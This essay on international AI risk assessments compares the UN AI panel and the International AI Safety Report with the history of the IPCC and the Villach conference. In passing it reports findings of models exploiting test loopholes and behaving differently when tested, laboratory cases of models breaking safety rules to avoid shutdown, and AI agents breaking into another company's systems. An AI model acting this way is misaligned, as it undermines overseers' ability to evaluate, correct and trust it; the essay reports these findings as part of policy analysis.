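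In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) praised the interim report's speed and balance but criticised how Britain had organised it. They wrote that the British government had set the procedures unilaterally and that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. The British government later said that the chair and the panel had agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true if the panel accepted rules that Britain had already written.

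They also object that the writers had no way to use companies' confidential data or to receive comments from the public. The lack of confidential data is a serious limitation, because much of the latest information about the most advanced models belongs to the companies that make them. Company reviewers can point out errors in a draft, but reviewing it does not oblige them to reveal what they know.

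### The editions so far

The 2024 rules provided for one report in two versions, an interim one in the second quarter of 2024 and a full one in the fourth. The interim version, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on time. The full version was about a month late.

| Date | Publication | Purpose or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | For the AI Seoul Summit |
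| 29 January 2025 | First full report | For the Paris summit in February |
| 15 October 2025 | First key update | Capabilities and their implications for risk |
| 25 November 2025 | Second key update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | For the India AI Impact Summit |

Pouget and colleagues say the interim report covers the growing capabilities of advanced AI, researchers' ability to test models and reduce their risks, and particular dangers such as malicious use. They call it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of those dangers. Ireland's panel member used the right to dissent to complain that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative".

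The first full report covered a wide range of harms, from cyberattacks to copyright. By October 2025, Bengio and the second report's two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, thought the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as they wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. So they published a first key update, on what the newest models could do. The Australian government's republished version of the next update, *Second key update* (2025), is dated less than six weeks later.

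### Findings on capabilities, misuse and loss of control

The second report found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. A year earlier, in early 2025, the figure was just under 10 minutes. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so these results describe that year's models.

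Bengio and colleagues call the progress "jagged" because the same systems still failed at some easier tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a small mistake during a long task. They also found that earlier improvements came largely from training bigger models on more data, while more of the recent ones came from refining models after their initial training and letting them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering.

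According to the International AI Safety Report, AI progress by 2030 might slow down, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. To make this range more concrete, the report uses four scenarios from the OECD and predictions, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, of what AI will be able to do.

The evidence on misuse is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has good figures on how often. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but the International AI Safety Report found that it was not yet widely used for manipulation in the real world.

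On cyberattacks, the International AI Safety Report cited both test results and real cases. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The same skill helps defenders find and fix flaws, so the report left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This uncertainty is part of the case for concern and a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice would succeed. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to know how much practical obstacles, rather than a lack of knowledge, hold people back.

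The International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes the first conclusion less reassuring, because a model that behaves differently during a test might have dangerous abilities that its developers miss.

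The experts have also disagreed about loss of control. In the first full report, they broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it, but differed greatly over how likely it was within the next several years. In the second report, the clearest disagreement is about jobs. Some economists expect new work to replace whatever AI automates, while others think employment and wages could fall considerably. Early data showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

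Most of these are disagreements among researchers in general, and the report does not show which of its contributors took which side. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors "differ on some points". The Irish dissent is more informative because it identifies both the country and its complaint, but that complaint was about the report's tone, which more evidence cannot settle.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report is meant to make the choice easier by showing what researchers know and where the gaps are. It does not tell governments how much evidence is enough, which would come close to a policy recommendation.

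### Why the second report covers less

The second report concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first report covered. Bengio and colleagues say they made this change after extensive consultation.

They argue that a careful review is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, and that the Bletchley declaration had emphasised frontier AI. They also wanted to complement work on AI's wider effects, including that of the UN's new scientific panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names Bengio as a co-chair of that panel. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues had recommended a similar division of labour, with a broad UN assessment and a separate yearly report on advanced AI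 by independent scientists.

The writers probably chose subjects more to avoid duplication than to fit the definition. Bias and privacy problems can arise in the newest models too, while the second report still covers ordinary errors, the job market and the effects of AI companions on lonely people. "Emerging" is therefore a looser category than "catastrophic", and the writers had to judge what belonged in it.

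In Cash and colleagues' terms, the narrower scope may make the report more credible but less relevant to some governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a focus on advanced AI's risks could frustrate countries more worried about missing the economic benefits. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the second report that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and fair access to computing power and data is essential. The report has no chapter on either subject.

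## Why did the UN create a second AI assessment, and what has it produced?

The UN's assessment of AI grew out of a process that began in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and all 193 member states could vote on who would write it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and has published shorter briefs since.

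### From an advisory body to a resolution

In October 2023 Guterres set up a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He asked this group of technologists and academics to recommend ways of governing AI safely, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). In September 2024 its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue open to every country.

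Governments accepted both ideas the same month, in an agreement on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact. They committed to a "multidisciplinary" scientific panel and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for discussing policy. They took another eleven months to agree on how the two would work.

Governments disagreed, in part, about how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in these talks, so this is a participant's account.

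The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that supporters valued different things. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted serious capacity-building (help for poorer countries to develop their own AI skills and infrastructure). Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

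The United States let the resolution pass, although it showed at the same meeting that it was willing to object in public. It demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. Six months later, it changed its position on the panel.

### Choosing the 40 members

The resolution required Guterres to hold an open call and recommend a list of names. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 was appointed. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

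Guterres had to consider candidates' expertise in AI, but also balance regions and genders, include people from countries at different levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. He could pick at most two people from any one country or employer, and no UN staff. The 19 women and 21 men on his list came from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and countries such as Burkina Faso, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one. Oweke notes that four members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments had widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies.

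On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the reasons countries gave. The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

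This is wrong as a description of the panel, which cannot regulate anything, but it makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. At the same meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, recalled their call for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI, so the Americans had some reason to think that supporters saw the panel as a first step.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against one member alone.

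Among the countries in favour, Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

### What the panel may do

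The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report should address questions that governments face without telling them which policies to choose. The panel reviews existing research and presents the report at the Global Dialogue. It can also issue briefs on particular topics, form working groups and consult outside experts. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

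The panel is an independent expert body, although an intergovernmental body created it and appointed its members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

Candidates must declare any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it has no procedure for removing a member with a conflict of interest from a discussion.

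In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for issuing its first report without its members' declarations of interest. They point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. In September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed leading AI companies. Published declarations would help outsiders judge such claims.

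The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI. The members take this to exclude autonomous weapons and military chemical or biological misuse. They can still study what criminals or terrorists might do with the same technology. The restriction probably made the resolution easier to pass, but it prevents a panel meant to inform every government from discussing some of the uses that worry governments most.

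The panel's future is also uncertain. Its members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027.

### Why have two assessments?

Bengio's team had already published the first full International AI Safety Report when the Assembly created the panel. The panel's *FAQ* answers the charge of duplication by contrasting the panel's continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". This is unconvincing, since the International AI Safety Report has now had two full editions.

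Pouget and colleagues made a better case in 2024, before either the resolution or the first full report. They argued that no single institution could do everything governments needed from an AI assessment. Involving more countries would slow the work down. Covering more subjects would win more support but make a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research would make a report more rigorous but leave out the companies' latest information.

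Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two processes with different strengths. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would work together for several years on a wide range of AI issues. Officials who had helped to produce the findings would be more likely to accept and use them. Independent scientists would continue to publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues suggested the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes as possible hosts for this report.

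The UN followed only half of this advice. Its panel covers a wide range of subjects, but independent experts write the report every year, and governments do not approve it. Pouget and colleagues had specifically warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might dilute the discussion of risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement.

So the two assessments differ much less in speed and independence than the original argument required. There is still a reasonable case for having both, based on subject matter and membership. The UN panel covers bias, privacy and the environment, which the second International AI Safety Report leaves out. It also looks at the questions about access that India's technology minister raised. Its members include experts from countries that had no nominee on the Safety Report.

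Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other, which makes the two even less separate. Pouget and colleagues thought that sharing some experts or staff could help coordinate the reports, but warned that too much entanglement could compromise the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive. Sharing a chair goes well beyond sharing a few advisers. One clear benefit is that he can stop the two teams from duplicating work.

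The drawback is that governments cannot treat the UN report as an independent check on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report at least seven times and adopts its idea of an "evidence dilemma". Their shared warning that safeguards are falling behind is therefore closer to one judgement with broader support than to two separate findings. The broader support still matters, because at the UN Bengio has to persuade a co-chair and 38 other colleagues.

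Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, raises a related concern about Bengio's several roles in British AI programmes. Kahl argues that each role may have proper rules without evidence that anyone checks how the roles fit together. The same could be said of Bengio's two chairmanships, although the General Assembly at least knew about the first when it appointed him.

### The preliminary report

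The panel had planned to present its first annual report in July 2026, but it called the document it released on 1 July "preliminary". Its next annual report is due in May 2027. Ressa said at the launch, according to a UN transcript, that the members had written the document in about a month and a half. They had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

The report shows signs of haste. In the chapter on economics, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60%" of jobs since 1945 and does not mention the United States.

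The report covers seven domains:

| Domain | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| AI science and its likely course | AI is moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting, and tests are not keeping up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where local conditions support them |
| The economy | The potential is large, but nobody knows who will get the benefits |
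| Security and the environment | AI agents widen the range of possible attacks, and risks are growing faster than protection |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Governments should look at how systems are designed to persuade people, and not only at individual posts |
| Culture, personal autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages poorly, and companion chatbots have spread ahead of the safety evidence |
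| Governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world results |

The evidence on capabilities consists largely of test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The figures stop in May 2026, which Ressa said already felt like a while ago.

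The panel is much less confident that anyone can control these systems. Models now score almost perfectly on many older tests, and may have memorised the answers to others. Some can detect that they are being tested. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concludes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and cites laboratory cases in which models broke safety rules to avoid being shut down.

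Much of this also appears in the International AI Safety Report. The UN report adds more about who controls AI and who can use it. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

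The panel argues that access alone will not close this gap. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Language is another obstacle. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

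The design of a product can matter as much as access to it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave only guided hints did 127% better. On a later test, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than expected, which suggests that they had relied on it for answers. Guided hints reduced this harm. The experiment is one of the report's best examples because whether the same technology helped or hurt depended on a choice that a developer or school could make.

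At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked for recommendations, for example on whether an international body should examine new models before release. The co-chairs declined each time. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. Guterres, who spoke before them, had no such restriction and told governments "do not wait".

The panel does not always follow this rule in writing. It says that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which is particularly awkward because the panel is a UN body suggesting more work for the UN.

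### Disagreements and gaps

The panel says its job is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but it does not say where its own members disagreed. Members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings and do not have to endorse every point. Ressa, however, told reporters that the report contained the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, calling it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." These descriptions don't quite match, because if members can reject individual points, some findings may lack unanimous support, and readers cannot tell which.

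The panel is more open about disagreements among other researchers, especially economists. Some expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, but in one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Early evidence on jobs is also mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

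Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they have different ideas of where AI is heading. But the panel's own report describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when respondents considered the same scenario for AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. If so, better forecasts of AI's capabilities would settle only a small part of the argument about jobs.

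The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Besides productivity and jobs, these are biological and chemical misuse, environmental effects, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the long-term effects on people and societies. It says AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop bioengineered agents, but the size of the risk remains "poorly understood". The International AI Safety Report reaches a similar conclusion.

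The panel began publishing thematic briefs in September. The first dealt with an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. Another covers capacity-building, the subject that China and the developing countries had pressed. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. The July report included neither topic in its examples of future briefs, so the panel appears willing to change its plans.

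### How critics received it

Tucker and colleagues published their criticism a week after the report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so they were not hostile to the idea. Their main complaint was that they could find no account of how the panel's members chose topics, weighed evidence or settled disagreements. This is a fair criticism, and Britain had asked for much the same information in February.

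They also object that the panel warns against companies testing their own products but then relies on evidence from those companies or from organisations close to them. This is partly true, since the section on cyberattacks draws heavily on what the AI company Anthropic reported about its own model. But the best-known measure of agents' progress, the length of the tasks they can complete, comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

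A third objection is that the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk first, reflecting the interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The text does not really support this, since most of the seven domains concern other subjects, and inequality, language, human rights and children receive a great deal of space. The impression may come more from the publicity, since the panel gives the report's "central warning" on its website as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI.

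In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped "human-defined" and "designed" in 2023, and the EU restored "designed" in its 2024 AI law. The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience, without mentioning objectives or designers.

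Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that policies based on the wording could overlook the people responsible for AI. Salvaggio connects the definition to Bengio's warnings about AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect. Salvaggio thinks such warnings focus attention on what a system can do rather than on who built it to do that.

The comparison of the definitions is accurate, but the conclusion goes too far. Elsewhere in the report, the panel says many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio quotes a similar passage with approval. The definition also has no legal force, and a government drafting a law would be more likely to start from the OECD's or the EU's.

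The panel does not appear to have replied. But two weeks before the essay came out, Bengio told reporters that AI "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it "under societal rules and incentives". If the panel added this point to its definition in 2027, it would answer most of Salvaggio's objection without changing any of its findings.

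## Which AI event corresponds to which climate event?

No single AI event corresponds to Villach, where scientists drew a policy conclusion from a finished assessment before governments took an interest. In AI, researchers issued a short public warning in May 2023, governments met at Bletchley that November, and experts completed the first full assessment in January 2025. The AI sequence was faster, though by how much depends heavily on which events one compares.

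In *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay for the OECD's AI website, Pouget (2024) concluded that AI's Villach had already happened. Pouget thought it was not yet clear which event people would regard as AI's Villach in forty years' time. The candidates were the release of ChatGPT, the open letters about existential risk, the Bletchley declaration, and perhaps the day a chatbot told a journalist it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

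ChatGPT and the chatbot that declared love for a user differ from the other events because neither involved a group of experts stating a finding. They resemble the hot summer of 1988, which got the public's attention when plans for the IPCC were already well advanced. In AI, public attention came first, which probably helps explain why so many leaders were willing to attend a summit.

### The two timelines

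The table below matches the UN AI Panel with the IPCC because people often compare the two, as United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) points out. The table counts months from the end of the Villach conference for climate events and from the end of the Bletchley summit for AI events.

| Stage | Climate | Months after Villach | AI | Months after Bletchley |
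|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warning | Villach conference, October 1985 | 0 | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | 5 before |
| Advisory group | AGGG first meets, July 1986 | 9 | UN High-Level Advisory Body, October 2023 | Less than 1 before |
| Political summit | Noordwijk ministerial conference, November 1989 | 49 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 0 |
| Agreement in principle on a panel | WMO Executive Council, June 1987 | 20 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 11 |
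| Formal creation of the panel | WMO Executive Council, June 1988 | 32 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 22 |
| Panel's first meeting | IPCC, November 1988 | 37 | UN AI Panel, March 2026 | 28 |
| First full report | IPCC, August 1990 | 58 | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | 15 |
| First report by the UN AI Panel | No equivalent | | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 32 |
| Start of treaty negotiations at the UN | Early 1991 | About 64 | None by early December 2026 | None by month 37 |

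The International AI Safety Report has by far the biggest lead. It came out 15 months after the Bletchley summit, while the IPCC's first report came out 58 months after the Villach conference. Counting from the same two meetings, the UN AI Panel was only nine or ten months ahead of the IPCC at each step of its creation. The panel's preliminary report came out after 32 months, but the United Nations promises its first "comprehensive" report in 2027. If that appears in May as planned, it will have taken 42 months.

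By early December 2026, as much time had passed since Bletchley as between Villach and the IPCC's first session. The IPCC had published nothing by that session, whereas AI already had two full editions of one assessment and a preliminary version of another. But neither the climate work nor the AI work had led to treaty negotiations by this stage.

Calls for a treaty also came about as long after Bletchley as after Villach. The Toronto conference asked for a framework convention 32 months after Villach. Nearly 35 months after Bletchley, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged the General Assembly to explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). The same week, more than 20 countries and the EU called for binding government oversight of frontier models. In November, Guterres asked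 governments to develop a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Governments are far from agreeing to this. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that he also said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about global warming. Two months later, a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from both the United States and the EU. The EU had just called for binding oversight, so not everyone who objected to the draft opposed rules.

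The Global Dialogue could not fill the gap because it does not negotiate treaties. Its mandate also covers only one more session, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Autonomous weapons are closer to a negotiation. At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding agreement to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, co-sponsored the forum. In November, governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). This is hardly a result of the AI assessments, since governments had already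 been discussing such weapons for 13 years and the UN AI Panel is not allowed to study military AI.

### Governments met first

In climate, Bolin's group started the SCOPE assessment in 1982, scientists met to consider it in 1985, and governments agreed on a panel in 1987. In AI, governments met first and then commissioned the assessment, and there was no equivalent of the 1985 scientists' conference.

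*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, could fill this gap by organising researchers to seek agreement and then communicate the results. The summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris were a poor substitute because they did not put researchers at the centre and often lacked prestige among scientists.

At the Villach conference, engineers and biologists heard about the trace gases for the first time, and Malone announced in front of colleagues that he had changed his mind. Circulating drafts cannot produce exchanges like these, and no reviewer of the International AI Safety Report has the job of deciding what governments should do about its findings.

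Bletchley looks more like the Toronto conference than Villach. Franz counts 341 delegates at Toronto, including 20 politicians and ambassadors, 118 advisers and senior officials, 73 physical scientists, 50 people from industry and energy, and 50 environmental activists. Bletchley had a similar mixture of people but was smaller. The main difference is that governments adopted the Bletchley declaration, while Toronto's delegates could only urge governments to cut emissions.

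The advisory groups don't match neatly either. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body proposed the UN AI Panel, whereas the IPCC overshadowed the AGGG. In some ways the AGGG was more like the International AI Safety Report. A note by WMO's Thomas Potter, *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU* (1986), describes a plan for independent experts to review greenhouse gas studies every two years and publish occasional assessments. It lists seven members, the six Agrawala names and the American geographer Gilbert White. Because Potter was writing at the time and worked for one of the sponsors, his note is good evidence that the accounts mentioning seven experts are right.

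The order is only partly reversed. Villach had intergovernmental sponsors, and AI researchers had issued warnings before Bletchley. But when governments at Bletchley warned of "catastrophic" harm, they had no joint international review of the evidence. The experts they commissioned could only refine that warning or cast doubt on it later.

### Did AI have a Villach moment?

Villach had five features that seem to have mattered. The experts spoke for themselves, they came from many countries, they put a joint finding in writing, a fairly new result made the problem seem more urgent, and their sponsors then did something about it. The four most plausible AI events compare as follows:

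| Feature of Villach | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts acting personally | Yes, but some ran AI companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many countries | Yes | Only a few | Yes | Yes |
| Joint written finding | One sentence | Short statements | Short declaration | Full assessment |
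| New result that raised urgency | No | No | No | Partly |
| Sponsors who then acted | No | No | Yes | Partly |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories offered no evidence beyond their own reputations, whereas Villach's participants could point to the SCOPE book. Britain announced its AI summit about a week later, which is probably too soon for the statement to have been the main reason.

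The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to Villach as an event. Senior scientists, mainly from China and a few Western countries, spend several days together and issue a joint statement. They first met in England in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The Dialogues resemble the 1985 Villach conference less than the 1987 workshops at Villach and Bellagio, where a small circle of concerned experts proposed maximum rates of warming. The Dialogues also have no sponsor with UNEP's access to governments.

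The January 2025 report is the only one of the four based on a proper review of the evidence. In December 2024, after the writing had finished, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio, the chair, added his own note about this result. The trace-gas paper also came late, but in time for the Villach participants to discuss it.

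It is also hard to credit the report with creating the UN AI Panel, because governments had committed to the panel in September 2024, four months before the full report came out. Britain, the report's sponsor, did act, but only by paying for more assessment.

Two publications from the UN AI Panel in 2026 also resemble Villach, but they came too late. A Villach moment has to be the first joint warning, and by September 2026 governments had been giving similar warnings for almost three years. When the panel released its preliminary report in July, Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know", according to a UN transcript. The panel's September brief on AI agents fits the Villach pattern better, because independent experts from many countries wrote it in response to a new event, the break-in by AI agents. Borenstein describes the brief as a warning of a slight but real chance of catastrophic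 and irreversible harm. It was dated 21 September, and Guterres called for more oversight of AI at the General Assembly the next day.

If one AI event has to be matched with Villach, the May 2023 statement is the best choice, because experts from many countries signed it and told the world early on that the risk deserved priority. The match is still weak. The Villach participants gave policy advice, which was new, and they based it on an assessment. The two AI assessments are supposed to avoid policy recommendations, and the experts who have given advice have done so in short statements without an assessment of their own. A future edition of either report could therefore be much more alarming and still lack the policy advice given at Villach.

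### In what sense were the AI assessments late?

The Villach scientists gave their warning before anyone could show that people had warmed the climate. The IPCC first found a "discernible human influence" ten years later, in 1995. AI's institutions followed Bletchley quickly, but the technology was already in wide use. ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when the summit opened. In November 2024, two months before the first full report, Pouget wrote that products based on language models had hundreds of millions of users and that most of the world's biggest companies used them.

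Measured from the first use of the technology, though, climate science responded much later than AI experts did, because factories and power stations had been burning coal for generations before 1985. The AI assessments were late in the narrower sense that people could already see some of the harm, because criminals were using AI for scams and fake images before Bengio's team wrote about it. But the reports are early on loss of control, since the 2026 edition found that AI systems could not yet cause it.

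A report can also be late in the sense that much of the available time has passed before it appears. The earliest date the Villach participants gave for the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide was about 45 years away. The first IPCC report appeared just under five years after Villach, or about a ninth of the way through that period. Pouget noted in 2024 that some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years, which would mean by late 2027. On that forecast, human-level AI would arrive within four years of Bletchley. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared nearly a third of the way through those four years, and the UN's preliminary report appeared two-thirds of the way through.

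The climate deadline, a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a physical benchmark that scientists can measure. Experts disagree even about what human-level AI would be, and at the time their estimates of when it would arrive differed by decades or more. Still, 15 months was slow if the short forecasts are anywhere near right.

### Starting the clock elsewhere

One objection to all these intervals is that neither Villach nor Bletchley was really the beginning. In a preface to its early assessments, the IPCC starts with the 1979 World Climate Conference and treats Villach as the point at which the work reached a "decision stage". The American Institute of Physics describes an even earlier meeting, in Stockholm in 1971, where experts from 14 nations could not agree whether pollution would warm or cool the planet but still warned of dangerous changes within a hundred years. Pouget writes that the IPCC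 "took nearly a decade to launch", which is right only if you count from about 1979 or 1980, because the launch came three years after the 1985 Villach conference.

The climate timeline could reasonably start earlier, with the first Villach meeting, which All Our Yesterdays dates to 17–22 November 1980. The AI timeline could start in December 2018, when Canada and France announced their International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

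| Months to the first full report | From the usual start | From an earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| Climate (August 1990) | 58, from October 1985 | 117, from November 1980 |
| AI (January 2025) | 15, from November 2023 | 74, from December 2018 |

With the usual dates, AI was almost four times as fast as climate, but with the earlier ones it was only about one and a half times as fast. Mixing the two sets of dates makes the result vary more. If the earlier dates are used only for climate, AI looks nearly eight times as fast, and if they are used only for AI, it is slower than climate.

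The case for the 1980 date is stronger, because the scientists at that meeting thought climate change was serious, even though they asked only for research. Trudeau and Macron were not responding to any joint expert warning.

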